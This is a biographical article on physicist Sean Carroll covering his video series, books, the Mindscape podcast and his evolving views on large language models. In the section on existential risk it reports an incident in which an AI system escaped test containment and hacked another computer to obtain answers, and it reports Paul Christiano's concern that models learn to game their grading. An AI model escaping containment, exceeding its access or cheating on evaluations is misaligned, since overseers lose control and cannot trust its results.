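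Carroll started his next project, the video series *The Biggest Ideas in the Universe*, as a public service. He bought a green screen and some tripods two days before everything closed for the pandemic in 2020, and went on to make 48 videos averaging an hour each. He aimed them at the gap between popular science books, where he has to fight to include three equations, and textbooks, which are full of them. In the second video, he explained that a derivative measures the slope of a curve and an integral measures the area under it. He skipped the techniques for calculating them because his viewers only needed to understand equations, not solve them. The sixteenth video, which covered gravity with the full geometry of curved space, drew about half a million views.

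The Harvard Gazette's *His dream?* (2023) describes how Carroll turned the videos into a trilogy. He argues in the series that ordinary readers can follow the actual equations of physics if someone tells them what the symbols mean. *Space, Time, and Motion* (2022) covers physics up to Einstein's theory of gravity, and *Quanta and Fields* (2024) covers quantum mechanics and particles. The third volume, *Complexity and Emergence*, is late. The Australian bookseller Readings listed the British edition, *The Biggest Ideas in the Universe 3* (2026), for June 2, 2026, and in July two listeners asked Carroll where it was. Another bookseller, Lehmanns, lists the same edition (2027) for about August 2027.

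*The Physics of Democracy* has taken longer still. Carroll was already writing it in January 2021. He had noticed that many physicists apply their methods to economics but almost none to politics. His plan for the book depended on long conversations with experts in other fields, which the pandemic prevented, and he was close to asking his publisher for a delay. In November 2026, the list of books on his website did not include it.

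### Mindscape

Carroll interviewed biologists, neuroscientists and philosophers for *The Big Picture*, and found that he liked it. He had been less happy interviewing people for the Higgs book, because it required anecdotes and life stories, while for *The Big Picture* he only had to ask about ideas. After finishing the book, he "had no more excuse to knock on people's doors", as he put it in Physics Today's *Author Q&A* (2019), and a podcast gave him a new reason to interview people.

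Carroll launched Mindscape in July 2018. In the launch post, he called it a hobby and said he would probably release an hour-long episode every two weeks, without advertisements at first. It soon became weekly, and most conversations now last between one and two hours. Episode 375, *Karen Lutfey Spencer on Dying and How to Prepare for It*, appeared on November 23, 2026. Since the launch, Carroll has released an average of about 45 numbered episodes a year, plus monthly question-and-answer episodes that aren't numbered.

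Carroll picks guests partly for contrast. He tries not to have two scientists in a row, and in 2021 he estimated that roughly one episode in ten was about theoretical physics. He looks for people who talk at length, because even a brilliant guest makes a poor episode if they give very short answers. He usually turns down authors who ask to come on to promote a book. He used to think interviews went better in person, but the pandemic forced him to record remotely, which was much less work and often sounded as good. He sends each guest a microphone and uses a service that records each speaker locally, so a bad connection does not spoil the sound.

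Carroll edits the podcast very little. In *Mindscape Podcast* (2019), an essay for the American Philosophical Association's blog, he wrote that he removes the occasional slip and sometimes adds something a guest asks for afterward. Editing, writing the notes and publishing take him about two hours per episode, not counting the interview and the reading, which he considers fun. Every episode has a full transcript, and he talks alone in some of them.

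Advertisers pay for part of the podcast, and the page for episode 375 carried six advertisements. Listeners can also contribute through Patreon, a website for recurring donations. Carroll writes in *About Mindscape* that contributors get a version without advertisements and can submit questions for the monthly "Ask Me Anything" episodes, which their donations fund. He receives more questions than he can answer, so he chooses mainly those he has something interesting to say about, and groups similar ones together. Contributors can mark a question as a priority, apparently only once in their lifetime.

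By January 2021 each Mindscape episode had more than 100,000 listeners. Carroll estimates that a popular science book sells tens of thousands of copies if the author is lucky. He still thinks a book is the best way to convey an idea, since it gives him a hundred thousand words to get it right. But people who hear the same voice on a podcast every week come to trust it, and he uses that trust to lead listeners who came for physics into philosophy, economics or law. He also learns from the conversations, and told Zierler that they were helping him move into fields beyond physics.

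## How AI entered his public commentary, 2023 to 2026

AI came up on Mindscape through guests, including two early ones, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who talked about an old division in the field. Symbolic AI gives a computer explicit facts and rules about the world. Connectionist AI feeds examples to a neural network, a web of simple units loosely modeled on brain cells, and adjusts the connections between them until the network gives the right answers. By 2023 the connectionist approach had plainly won. Its most famous product was the large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text and is then trained further to answer users and carry out tasks.

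In March of that year Carroll, in *Raphaël Millière on How Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, asked Millière, a philosopher at Columbia University, whether such systems think. Millière began by explaining how an LLM is trained. The model starts as a set of random numbers, 175 billion of them in GPT-3. It receives the start of a sentence, such as "Paris is the capital of", and guesses the next word. If the guess is wrong, an algorithm works backward through the network and adjusts the numbers slightly to make "France" more likely. After many repetitions on a large part of the internet, people rank the model's answers by how helpful, harmless and honest they are, and further training steers the model toward the kind they prefer.

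To Carroll, predicting the next word did not sound like thinking, but ChatGPT's replies sounded self-aware. He had spent that morning trying and failing to convince it that it was conscious.

### "AI Thinks Different"

By November 2023 he had a firmer view. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had just fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and rehired him within days. According to rumor, its unreleased Q-Star system was close to artificial general intelligence (AGI). In a solo episode, *AI Thinks Different*, Carroll (2023) defined AGI as AI that resembles a human in its tendencies as well as its abilities, and called claims that it was near "extremely wrong". As a physicalist, he saw no barrier in principle to a computer doing everything a brain does, but he disagreed with AI researchers about what general intelligence is.

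LLMs still impressed him. ChatGPT had drafted a syllabus for his course on naturalism, and the draft reminded him of a topic, which he added. The first reading it listed sounded perfect and was attributed to a philosopher he knew, but it did not exist. He expected AI to matter at least as much as smartphones, and possibly as much as electricity.

His main claim was that LLMs have no world model, meaning an internal representation of how things are that a system can use to work out answers it has not seen. LLMs are trained to produce plausible sentences, not to build a world model, and Carroll thought it would be remarkable if building one turned out to be the best way to do that. Humanlike answers could not show whether an LLM had a world model, because it is trained to give them either way.

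Listeners disputed this in the comments. Several wrote that text is full of information about the world, so a network that predicts text well may have to capture some of it. One pointed out that evolution never selected people for understanding black holes, yet people came to understand them. Another objected that Carroll treated a world model as something a system either has or lacks, though people have better and worse ones. These objections are strong. The argument from training shows only that training doesn't guarantee a world model, so Carroll's case depends mostly on his tests.

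Carroll also argued that LLMs have no feelings or goals. An organism stays alive by keeping its internal state within narrow limits while entropy rises around it, and evolution has given it feelings such as hunger, pain, boredom and anxiety that tell it when something needs fixing. If he stood silently in front of a class, the students would grow annoyed or worried. If he opens ChatGPT and types nothing, it does not get annoyed, and he can resume the conversation a day later as if no time had passed. A programmer could make it complain after ten minutes, but Carroll would call that fake annoyance, since nothing inside the program needs correcting. He could imagine engineers giving AIs bodies, letting them compete and die, and letting the survivors pass on their traits, but LLM developers were not doing this.

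For this reason he thinks words such as "values" are misleading. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI ordered to make paperclips turns the world into paperclips. Carroll answered that having an order is not the same as having a value. On his constructivist view, morals start from what people already care about, and an LLM doesn't care about anything. He did not object to research on keeping AI from harming people, but he wanted researchers to call it AI safety instead of "value alignment".

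Carroll thought the real discovery was how easily a machine could sound human without thinking like one. Many skeptics had assumed that fluent machines would have to wait until someone understood the brain. He suggested that people may be simpler than they like to believe, in which case a long enough table of stock responses would cover most of what they say. Or they may be complicated but run mostly on autopilot, which would explain why it is hard, though possible, to catch an LLM out.

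### The skillet, the primes and the chessboard

Carroll needed questions that an AI model would get wrong if it relied on familiar phrases. He tried several on 2023 systems, which far stronger models have since replaced.

Carroll asked ChatGPT whether he would hurt himself by picking up a cast-iron skillet with his bare hands if he had used it the day before to bake a pizza at 500 degrees. The skillet would have cooled overnight, but ChatGPT warned of severe burns. He thought the rest of his question, which sounds like the start of a warning about hot pans, had outweighed the word "yesterday".

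Carroll asked GPT-4, a stronger model, whether the product of two integers becomes more likely to be prime as the integers grow. He wanted it to say that the chance never changes because it is always zero. He admitted that he should have excluded 1, since 1 × 7 is prime. GPT-4 first answered that the chance is small and shrinks, which is right if 1 is included. Two numbers picked at random from 1 to 10 have a prime product 8 percent of the time, because one of them must be 1 and the other 2, 3, 5 or 7. For numbers from 1 to 100, the chance is 0.5 percent. But GPT-4 also wrote that two integers greater than 1 can never have a prime product, and then concluded that their product is "almost always" composite. That contradiction supports Carroll's point better than the answer he first complained about.

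Carroll found his chess question the most convincing. He asked GPT-4 whether White or Black would generally win on a board whose opposite edges join, so that a piece leaving one side reappears on the other. GPT-4 wrote several paragraphs about how strategy would change and suggested that White might keep some of its usual first-move advantage.

The starting position decides the game. White's main pieces stand on the bottom row and Black's on the top row, and joining the edges makes those rows neighbors, with the two kings side by side. Carroll said that White, who moves first, takes Black's king. A commenter replied that Black wins because White starts in checkmate. Black's queen, a bishop and a knight all attack White's king, so White can escape only by moving it. But each square next to it holds a white piece, Black's king, or a black piece that Black's king protects, so White has no legal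 move under the ordinary rules. Another commenter called the position itself illegal because both kings are in check.

No normal game begins under any of these readings, and GPT-4 missed this. Carroll's own answer was open to dispute, but he was right that GPT-4's reply showed no sign of having examined the board. One such failure cannot show that a system lacks a model of anything, and Carroll called none of his tests definitive.

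### Existential risk and present harms

Carroll left existential risks, meaning those that could end humanity, to the last few minutes of the episode. People who worry about these risks argue that humans could not control an AI far more intelligent than they are, and that even a tiny chance of extinction deserves attention. Carroll replied that AI also has a tiny chance of saving humanity from a likelier threat, such as nuclear war, so a small chance of extinction does not by itself make AI a net danger. He also rejected the talk of godlike intelligence, which he thought came from applying words meant for humans to LLMs.

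He worried more about misinformation, and about the use of software that is usually right but sometimes wrong to help decide who gets parole, a job or health insurance. He wanted society to regulate these uses first, and expected that doing so would make stronger systems safer too. That is plausible where the same measures apply to current and stronger systems, but less so for dangers that appear only in much more capable ones.

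Carroll's doubts about machine values give a reason to doubt that an AI would want power for human reasons, but they don't address whether training could reward harmful behavior. A listener argued in 2023 that an LLM could pick up goals from its training, much as humans picked up theirs from evolution. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, made a related argument at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards systems for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. A system doesn't need hunger, boredom or morals to do this.

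Carroll sounded more worried by August 2026. In that month's question-and-answer episode of Mindscape, he described a recent incident in which an OpenAI system broke out of its containment during a test and hacked another computer to find the answers. He said OpenAI had switched off the safeguards for efficiency. He called AI very dangerous, but only because of "good old natural human stupidity", and predicted that people would cause AI disasters by giving systems too much freedom. The incident also fits Christiano's worry, because the system cheated on its test once people had removed the safeguards.

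### The conversation with Chandra Sripada

Carroll revised part of his 2023 position after talking to Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, in an episode he released on August 10, 2026. Carroll accepted that LLMs pass the Turing test, which counts a machine as thinking if nobody can tell its answers from a person's. He considered the test too weak, because an LLM might reach the same answers in a very different way from a person. He had long been struck by mistakes that no human would make, such as miscounting the r's in "strawberry".

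Sripada attributed that mistake to the way an LLM receives text, which is normally as tokens (words or pieces of words) rather than letters. Millière had given the example of "freedom" arriving as "free" and "dom". A mistake about letters is therefore very weak evidence about how well the model reasons.

A model that writes one word at a time can still plan ahead. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the LLM Claude, gave a model a line of verse ending in "grab it" and examined its internal activity. They found that the model had arrived at "rabbit" as the next rhyme before it wrote the words leading up to it.

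Much of Sripada's other evidence came from quirks that psychologists had found in people decades earlier. People who hear a list of words remember the first and last ones best, and recalling one word tends to bring back its neighbors, especially the one that came after it. LLMs show the same pattern with lists in their input. They also have trouble with sentences such as "The horse raced past the barn fell". Readers take "raced" as the main verb and have to start over when they reach "fell". (The sentence is about a horse that someone raced past the barn.)

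Sripada's laboratory ran an experiment on Gemma 2B, a small model trained only to predict text. The researchers told it that a crayon was red and added a rule that swapped the names of two colors, so that the correct reply was "blue". They found one pathway in the network pushing toward the automatic answer, "red", and another applying the rule. A very long rule weakened the pathway that applied it, much as a heavy mental load makes it harder for people to override a habit.

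This partly answers Carroll's objection that humanlike output proves nothing. Developers train LLMs to sound human, but not to forget the middle of a list, and the rhyme and crayon studies looked at the mechanism as well as the output. Sripada thinks the resemblance comes from prediction, which many cognitive scientists now see as central to the brain too. He also favors the idea that very hard problems have few workable solutions, so different systems end up with similar ones.

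He conceded that an LLM needs far more language than a child does. By his figures, a child may learn to speak from about 100 million tokens, while an LLM needs 100 to 300 billion, or 1,000 to 3,000 times as many. He also warned that he was deliberately leaning toward one side because he thought listeners knew the other better.

Carroll also described a mistake that tokens do not explain. A person 500 feet from a car wash wants to get their car washed and asks an LLM whether to drive or walk, and the LLM recommends walking. This is the same sort of mistake as the one in his skillet example three years earlier. Sripada admitted that he had been about to give the same answer, which makes the mistake poor evidence of an alien mind, though it does not explain it.

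In his introduction to the episode, Carroll said it had "shifted my credences in important ways". He thought Sripada made a persuasive case that LLMs have rediscovered human ways of thinking in important respects, and said he would shift back if new evidence pointed the other way. This undercuts his 2023 view that LLMs had learned to sound human without thinking as humans do, but doesn't change his views on feelings and values. He added that none of this makes LLMs conscious or responsible moral agents.

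### Consciousness and agency

A week before the Sripada episode, Carroll answered listeners' questions on both subjects. One listener asked whether "J-space", which an Anthropic paper described as a small set of internal patterns that lets a model use a concept without writing it down, amounted to access consciousness. Philosophers use that term for information that a mind can draw on in reasoning and speech, and distinguish it from phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience feels like.

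Carroll said that LLMs have neither kind of consciousness. In the Mindscape episode he accepted the research, which he had not read in detail, but compared its conclusion to a man who photocopies a page reading "I'm alive" and decides that the copier is alive. The comparison is a good argument against trusting an LLM's statements about itself, but a weaker one against this research, because the researchers' evidence was internal activity that affects the answers, and access consciousness depends on what a system can do with information. Carroll conceded that academics had done a bad job of stating in advance what would count as consciousness in a computer.

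Carroll is more open to the idea that consciousness depends on the body. In conversation with Sripada, he brought up the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who argues that consciousness may require living processes such as metabolism, in addition to the flow of information between neurons. Carroll found this plausible and close to his own thinking, and it fits his earlier emphasis on organisms that must keep themselves alive. Sripada said he went back and forth on the question.

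Asked what makes something an agent, Carroll said it must at least have goals and be able to think about how to reach them. A dog that meets an obstacle looks for another way to get what it wants, if not very cleverly, while a ball rolling down a hill does not. He grouped LLMs with the ball, along with bacteria and thermostats. That is hard to reconcile with the OpenAI incident he had described earlier in the same episode, in which a system that could not get the answers one way found another. He could reply that the goal was OpenAI's and not the system's, but then his argument would depend on the system having no goals of its own, and no longer on it being unable to find new routes.

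### AI in physics and in his own work

In 2023 Carroll doubted that LLMs would soon have the insights that cutting-edge science needs, though he acknowledged that he might be wrong. He said that an LLM asked about an open problem such as dark matter would only repeat what people had already written.

One result from 2026 tests that directly. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes how the physicist Suvrat Raju and colleagues collected 50 theoretical physics problems for a test called TheoPhysEval. Other physicists supplied solutions they had never published, so no model could have memorized them, and a typical problem would take a leading expert about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to get nearly 90 percent right. When the researchers showed it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it instead found subtle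 errors in the human solutions. Its final score was 49 out of 50, at an average cost of less than $3 per correct answer.

So LLMs can do more in physics than repeat what people have published. By August 2026, however, Carroll had a different doubt. He told Mindscape listeners that most of his research consists of working out which equations to solve, and that LLMs were no good at this. TheoPhysEval does not settle that claim, because its problems were well-defined calculations. Raju told Kagan-Kans that physicists can keep asking AI about open research, but that this is no longer an evaluation.

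Carroll also expects AI to change mathematics sooner than physics. A proof settles a mathematical conjecture, and a computer can check that proof, while a conjecture about dark matter needs experiments. In Carroll's *AMA* (2026) for November, three listeners raised OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. The proof is a mathematical result, and only experiments can show whether nature follows the theory.

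In his research, Carroll uses LLMs for small jobs, such as plotting the solutions to the equations in his paper on a cyclic universe. They help him more with his popular books, where he often knows a subject well enough to notice when an LLM is wrong, but not well enough to know every relevant paper. He never uses them to write, because he thinks that would defeat the purpose and destroy readers' trust.

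Carroll says he has no talent for predicting the next ten years, and he told Mindscape listeners that he did not know whether he was an optimist. He knew of no other technology whose uses and misuses were both so powerful and so easy to confuse. He told a young computer scientist who feared for their career that computers would take over some respectable research and that nobody could prevent it. Even if computers became better than people at all of mathematics, he said, people would still want to understand the results and might do mathematics for pleasure, as they still play chess. He compared this to mechanical watches, which survived cheaper and more accurate quartz watches by becoming luxury goods.

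Carroll no longer gives take-home exams, because students can now use AI to get good grades on work done at home without learning. Universities have long told students to aim for good grades, assuming that they would learn something by working for them.
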